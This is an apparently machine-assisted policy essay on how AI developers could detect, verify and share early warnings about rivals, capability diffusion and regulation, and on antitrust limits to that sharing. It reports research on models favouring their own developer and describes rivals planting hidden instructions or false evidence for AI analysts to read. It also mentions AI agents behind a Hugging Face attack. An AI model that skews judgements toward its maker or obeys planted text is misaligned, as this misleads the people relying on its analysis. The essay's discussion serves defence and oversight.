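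More lists make it possible to test some of these assumptions. The National Academies' *General Approaches to Capture-Recapture Sampling* describes models that allow for dependence between lists and for differences between individuals. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (Dulce Rubio and Kennedy, 2024) assumes only that dependence between some of the lists is limited among people whom the other lists miss. But nobody observes those people, so even this weaker assumption requires judgement. A third list from a cloud company or a government agency would help most if it were based on a different method of finding actors from the first two.

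In computer security, Geer (2015) discussed using the method to estimate how many software flaws remain undiscovered, citing 1993 work on errors in software designs. No AI developer appears to have published such an estimate for hostile actors. Even an inaccurate estimate could be useful as a warning. In an example by Cook, one software tester finds 15 bugs and another finds 20, with three in common. The formula gives 100 bugs in total. That number may be quite wrong, but the small overlap suggests that the testers have missed many more than the 32 they found.

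### AI models as monitoring analysts

Applying these corrections takes a lot of reading, and AI models can sort filings, bills, forum posts and server records far faster than staff. Developers already use models for part of this work, such as classifying conversations. Using them to forecast outside threats is less established, and no developer appears to have published scores for such forecasts.

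The best public evidence on how well models forecast compared with people comes from ForecastBench, which tests both on the same questions about future events. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported a Brier score (lower is better) of about 0.08 for superforecasters and about 0.10 for the best model, GPT-4.5. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Much stronger models have come out since, so models may already have caught up. However, many of the benchmark's questions are about things with long records, such as share prices and economic statistics. A model that forecasts these well may still be poor at predicting a rival's first release of a new kind of model.

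Tests on past events can make models look better than they are. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that information from after the event can leak into such a test through the model's training data or the search results it reads. For example, a model asked to predict the veto of SB 1047 may already have read about it. A developer should therefore score its AI analysts only on questions whose answers nobody knew when the model answered.

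A model may also misjudge evidence about the company that made it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), Lehr, Cikara and Banaji found that four widely used models linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives more than with competitors'. The preference vanished when the researchers used the models through an API, where the models often didn't recognise themselves. It came back when they gave a model an identity, even a false one. These findings give a developer good reason to check for this bias, but most of the work used word associations and product or job evaluations, so it doesn't establish that a model would misjudge a threat.

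Staff can easily check whether a model favours its own developer by giving it the same evidence twice, with the names of the developer and a rival swapped. If the model estimates a 30% chance that the company's agents caused an attack when its developer is named, and 45% when the rival is named, the names alone account for the difference. Replacing all names with "Company A" and "Company B" also helps, unless other details identify the companies. A developer can also use another company's model, although that model may favour its own maker.

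Errors in sources are probably a more common problem. The Straits Times put an AI-generated summary above the Reuters report on Anthropic's October figures. The summary states that the new safeguards cut distillation attacks by 90% to 99%, but the report gives that figure for the amount of data harvested, not the number of attacks. An AI analyst that read only the summary would record a change in rivals' behaviour that Anthropic never claimed. People also make this mistake, as in KultureGeek's headline.

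Asking several models won't necessarily catch such an error, because they may all read the same article. Each claim in an AI analyst's notes should therefore cite the original source and its date, and a separate check should compare dates across sources. That check would have caught the inconsistent dates in the September advisory on distillation.

Hostile actors can also plant text to mislead AI analysts. A rival that expects these models to read a forum could hide instructions there or post false evidence that it has fallen behind. A model that reads such material should not be able to ban accounts, change thresholds or send warnings. Staff should also score the model's forecasts about its own developer separately. If its Brier score is worse on those questions, for example 0.25 compared with 0.15 on questions about rivals, people should answer the questions about the developer themselves.

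## Sharing a warning and acting on it

A warning from a person or an AI model helps only if it reaches someone who can change a plan in time. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that leading AI developers support, published the brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026. The brief argues that companies with written playbooks and tested escalation procedures respond better than those that improvise under pressure. That advice concerns incidents that have already happened, but a developer can prepare for warnings in the same way.

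### From alert to decision

A developer could adopt a path like this one, which is a proposal and not any company's published procedure:

| Step | Who does it | Deadline | What they record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | Analyst on duty | Same day | Original source and estimated probability |
| Check it | A second analyst who didn't raise it | 2 days | Other explanations, including the developer's own releases, bans and agents |
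| Take small, reversible precautions | Head of security | 3 days | What changed and how to undo it |
| Decide on larger measures | A named executive or their deputy | 7 days | The decision, the reasons and any dissent |
| Review the result | Someone outside the monitoring team | 3 months | What happened and what the response may have prevented |

Only two people need to approve anything in the first week. Five approvals in a row, at three days each, would take 15 days, which is longer than the notice rivals got of GPT-4o from an anonymous leaderboard entry. If the executive misses the deadline, the small precautions should stay in place until someone cancels them, so that they don't lapse just because the executive was busy.

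The record should include dissent because, in Grabo's experience, the judgement closest to correct often came from a minority of analysts. It also has to show what the developer did after the warning, so that a reviewer doesn't mistake an averted threat for a false alarm.

### A worked case

Suppose a laboratory releases an open-weight model and claims that it matches a closed model whose hacking skills a frontier developer considers dangerous. Laboratories tend to overstate their own models' performance, so the developer initially estimates a 20% chance that the new model has reached the dangerous level.

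The developer then runs its private hacking tasks. A model at the dangerous level would pass 80% of the time and a weaker one 20% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. The developer next gives the model ten attempts at a simulated network attack. A dangerous model would succeed at least once 90% of the time and a weaker one 15% of the time, so at least one success multiplies the odds by six. An outside evaluator then repeats the tests, and a positive result multiplies the odds by five.

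| Evidence so far | Chance that the model is dangerous | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own claim | 20% | Download the model and start testing on the same day |
| It passes the private tasks | 50% | Give maintainers of widely used software extra access to the closed model, and ask a government institute to run its own tests |
| It completes the network attack | 86% | Warn other developers and brief the government, with the test records attached |
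| An outside evaluator confirms the result | 97% | Publish advice for defenders and revise release plans that assumed a longer lag |

If the model fails the network attack, the chance falls from 50% to about 11%. The developer can then stop the emergency work, though the maintainers may as well keep their access. These figures assume that the tests don't share errors. But one badly configured copy of the model could spoil both internal tests, so the outside evaluator should set up its own copy.

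Most of these responses help defenders, because the developer can't restrict a model that anyone can download. The Frontier Model Forum's report on mitigations covers both access controls, such as checking users' identities, and support for outside defenders. Tightening the closed model's filters wouldn't stop anyone from using the open-weight model, and might block people investigating an attack, as happened to Hugging Face. The developer also shouldn't use the result as an excuse to relax its own safeguards, since a rival's dangerous capability is only one of the three things it would have to prove first.

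The response starts at 50% because nobody can withdraw published parameters. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. A model that is good at hacking may be far less dangerous than that, but its release is just as permanent. A public warning comes last because it is also hard to take back, and attackers can learn from it which model to download.

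### What developers tell one another

In March 2025, the FMF's member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *FMF Information Sharing*, the Frontier Model Forum's page on the agreement, lists three categories:

- weaknesses in models, such as ways to get past their safeguards
- threats, such as the methods of people trying to break into or manipulate models
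- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Members may use the information they receive for nine purposes, including improving tests, fixing weaknesses and planning for incidents. All nine are limited to safety and security, so a company can't use what it learns about a rival's difficulties to time a product launch.

The worked case fits the third category. None of the categories covers a warning that a rival will release a model in March or that a bill is about to pass. So the agreement covers capability diffusion reasonably well but leaves each developer to monitor competitors and regulation on its own.

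The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, an update from February 2026, reports that members had shared information about security weaknesses and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Forum says this led to concrete improvements at member companies. It hasn't said how many warnings members sent or how quickly anyone acted on them, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works as a warning system.

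The agreement's channel is best known for its use against distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF to detect unauthorised copying. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the FMF declined to comment. A fuller version of the story, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, adds that the exchange remained limited because the companies weren't sure what competition law allowed.

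Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), that members had been cautious even in discussing how to identify distillation and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The article also lists information that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, believes companies could usefully share: account identifiers, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts.

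A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two companies can compare hashes to check whether they received the same prompt, without showing each other what their customers wrote. But changing one word changes the hash, and the campaigns that Anthropic described used tens of thousands of variations on a prompt. Hashing would catch only exact repeats unless the companies first reduced the variations to a common template.

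### How competition law limits the exchange

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others by weighing their harm to competition against their benefits to it. Safety arguments don't fit easily into that test. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

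A monitoring team takes less antitrust risk by sharing evidence than by agreeing with other developers on a response. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* lists threat indicators, model weaknesses, malicious uses and defensive techniques as safer subjects to discuss. Release dates, training investment and the pace of development are much riskier. In the worked case, a developer could send its test records to the other FMF members fairly safely, but proposing that they all postpone their next releases would be much riskier.

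Some defences need that kind of agreement. Suppose three American companies have models with similar hacking skills, and two of them let only trusted partners use their models, to prevent distillation. If the third sells its model to everyone, a copier can distil that one instead. The restriction works only if all three adopt it, but an agreement to do so could look like an illegal limit on output.

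Antitrust law appears to have changed little in 2026, although federal agencies were considering new guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024. In February 2026, DLA Piper (2026) reported that the agencies were accepting comments on a replacement until 24 April. By the autumn, the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, and its acting antitrust chief had offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern.

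*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies wanted more than guidance and had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to keep out smaller competitors. Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

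A bill introduced on 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, takes a narrower approach. It would protect companies that share information, help one another or coordinate delays to address any of six listed risks, including distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and notify the Justice Department before any coordinated delay. The bill has sponsors from both parties, but it will lapse in January if Congress hasn't passed it. Just Security's article, written by people who helped develop the idea, argues strongly for the bill.

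Developers can reasonably tell officials who say existing law is enough that guidance from federal agencies doesn't stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, September 2026) covers a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development. The suit may fail, but it gives company lawyers a reason to block even harmless exchanges. Until the law is clearer, the cautious approach is for developers to share evidence in writing through the Frontier Model Forum and then decide on their responses separately.

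### Channels to government

The FMF distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and mostly voluntary, from incident reporting, where a company must notify an authority after a defined event. Sharing an early warning is nearly always voluntary. California's 15-day reporting duty and New York's future 72-hour duty cover safety incidents with a company's own models. The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A developer that discovers another laboratory's dangerous open-weight model has no incident of its own to report under these rules.

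No federal law in the United States requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. The White House accord of September doesn't set a reporting deadline either. The president's Super Intelligence Force has told laboratories to report incidents and is working on a mechanism for this, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the Force isn't a regulator. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could win large majorities in both parties, though he calls these signs less clear.

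Many developers already have voluntary contacts with CAISI, the government's testing centre. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) asked Congress to strengthen such channels instead of building new ones, and to clarify when information that companies volunteer could become public. Meserole represents the industry, but his concern is reasonable, because a company that tells the government about a dangerous ability also puts its own product at risk. The executive branch imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days after becoming concerned about them.

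In August 2026, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed a more ambitious channel, a weekly federal AI risks council (Oman Observer, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, 2026). Technical leaders from the frontier laboratories would meet with senior intelligence and security officials. They would examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and Chinese models, and ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was.

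Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in the council's knowledge, and steps to reduce the risk. The assessment would go to one White House official, who could order more tests or an emergency response, or take the matter to the president. The plan needs no new agency or law. It builds on a CISA programme, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which competing companies already shared threat information.

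Naming one responsible official is the best part of the proposal, because before Pearl Harbor no one in the agencies had to put the evidence together. But a council that always looks for the most dangerous explanation will often find one. If it raised a false alarm in one week out of ten, the official would receive about five a year and might soon start ignoring its warnings. Each scenario should therefore include a probability that someone later scores against what happened.

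A weekly meeting is also too slow for some cases. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source of the Hugging Face attack within four days of Hugging Face's public announcement, and the council might not have met in that time. Hugging Face held the revealing server name but wasn't a frontier laboratory, so it might not have had a seat. A telephone line open to any victim would have helped more.

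### Should a public body do this work?

The main argument for a public body is that it can combine evidence that no single company would act on. Suppose a threat has a 2% chance of being real, and four developers each see a weak sign that triples the odds. Each developer alone would estimate the chance at about 6% and do nothing. If the signs are independent, together they raise the chance to about 62%. If all four come from the same leaked document, the chance stays at about 6%, so the body needs to see the developers' sources as well as their conclusions.

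*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a warning system based on this idea and modelled on banking regulation. The system would issue a warning if the same type of attack on safeguards worked against two or more laboratories within a reporting period, or if several laboratories crossed a dangerous capability threshold at about the same time. A public body could also collect such evidence from each company separately, which avoids some of the competition problems. Developers have more reason than a public body to find that a rival's model is dangerous or that their own is safe.

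Developers hold the usage data, know about unreleased models and can change a release within days. Governments often lack the staff and money to replace them. Delo's article puts the annual budget of the US testing centre at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AI Security Institute.

Developers should collect signals and take their own precautions without waiting for an official assessment. A public body should combine the signals, because an individual company can't see enough of them and might gain from exaggerating. At present, the United States largely lacks a public body that does this.

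### A model of warnings in a race

Even a correct warning may not lead to joint action if the company that receives it suspects the sender of exaggerating the risk. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses this problem for two competing laboratories, each with a private early-warning system. Each laboratory decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its warning evidence to the other.

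An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new training method is dangerous. Laboratory A's system raises a warning in 90% of cases where the danger is real and in 5% of cases where it isn't. After a warning, A puts the danger at 67%. Laboratory B sees only A's announcement, and knows that A would benefit if B slowed down. If B thinks A would announce a danger in 60% of the cases where none exists, then B's estimate is:

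(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 0.14

A is telling the truth, but B's estimate has barely moved from 10%.

The paper's first result is what it calls a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. In this trap, laboratories fear losing their position in the race, so they set their risk threshold for acting too high, and even compelling warnings don't lead to coordinated action.

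To continue the example, suppose a safety project costs each laboratory $2 million and would avoid a $10 million loss if the danger is real. If both start together, the project is worthwhile above a 20% risk. A laboratory that starts alone also loses $5 million by falling behind, so starting alone is worthwhile only above a 70% risk. A's estimate of 67% is too low to justify starting alone.

If both projects are already running, a laboratory that stopped would save $2 million and gain another $2 million from getting ahead, so it keeps going as long as it puts the risk above 40%. At a risk of 67%, both laboratories will continue if they have already started, but otherwise they may never start. A would start if it could count on B to follow, but B believes the risk is only 14%, so it won't follow.

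The second result is that selective disclosure, such as showing only the worst evidence to make a warning more alarming, can destroy trust in everything a laboratory shares. Suppose a harmless method gives an alarming result in 20% of tests. The chance of three alarming results in three tests is 0.8%, but the chance of at least three in ten tests is about 32%. If A reports three alarming results without saying how many tests it ran, B can't tell which case applies and has good reason to assume that A ran more tests and left out the other results.

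### Comparing the model with events in 2026

The sharing of distillation evidence fits the model's explanation of trust. Each company can check its own records for the same accounts, so a false claim would be easy to expose, and the sender isn't asking its rivals to slow down. But companies seem to have held back even though they believed one another, and the obstacle they complained about was competition law, which the model doesn't include.

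The autumn's debate on slowing down is a harder test. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to pace its development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* records that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the call the same day. The FTC, which the model doesn't include, voiced the suspicion of manipulation that might have been expected from rivals caught in the trap. Public support is easy to give, however, and doesn't show that either company lowered the level of risk at which it would act.

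OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some work, apparently without waiting for each other, which counts against a strict version of the trap. But they acted after incidents and safety problems involving their own models, so these pauses don't show whether a private warning from a rival would have been enough. The Hugging Face attack was also public and had been examined by outside researchers, so nobody had to rely on OpenAI's word that something had gone wrong.

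*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster won't slow a winner-takes-all race unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for damage. The disaster could even speed up the race if each side thinks it is ahead. The pauses of 2026 seem to contradict this, although the attack also led to official investigations, which changed the companies' incentives.

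Real races also have more than two competitors. In Gan's model (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026), each laboratory races harder as the number of laboratories grows, and one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In the paper's illustrative calibration, three racing laboratories get through the most dangerous period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. The laboratories also slow to the coordinated pace if every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once, because none can get ahead.

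Gan's result seems to conflict with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which more information makes a race more dangerous, but the two models involve different kinds of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, laboratories learn who is ahead, which leaves the lead in place, while in Gan's model they share the findings that create the lead. Attackers could also read published findings, so Gan's result doesn't support publishing methods for building dangerous skills.

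### What makes a warning believable

The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival can nearly verify the evidence itself. The worked case comes close to this, because any developer can download the open-weight model and repeat the tests. The sender should provide all tasks, settings and transcripts, including failed attempts, and say how many tests it ran so that nobody has to guess what it left out.

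Warnings about an unreleased model are much harder to check. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this by assuming that a company's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed could confirm the danger without revealing how the developer built the model. Zvi, in *AI #195*, described OpenAI's new arrangement in November as "somewhat embedded evaluators". The external auditors promised under the White House accord could also help. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that an independent committee should meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether the companies are complying with the accord. A rival should trust an evaluator more if the sender can't choose the tests, edit the findings or end the contract after a bad result.

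A sender can also make its warning more believable by accepting a loss larger than what it would gain from a false warning. In the example, suppose A would gain $3 million by tricking B into slowing down. If A first pauses its own release at a cost of $4 million, it would lose money by lying. B can then go back to assuming that A's false warnings are honest errors, which happen in 5% of harmless cases. Its estimate of the chance that the threat is real rises from 14% to 67%, above the 40% at which B would join in.

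Anthropic's pause in November was a signal of this kind, but rivals can't easily tell how much Anthropic lost by pausing. A company that was short of computing power, or that expected praise from investors, might lose little by waiting. Anthropic could make its loss clearer by publishing its planned releases, their dates, and the test results that would let it resume.
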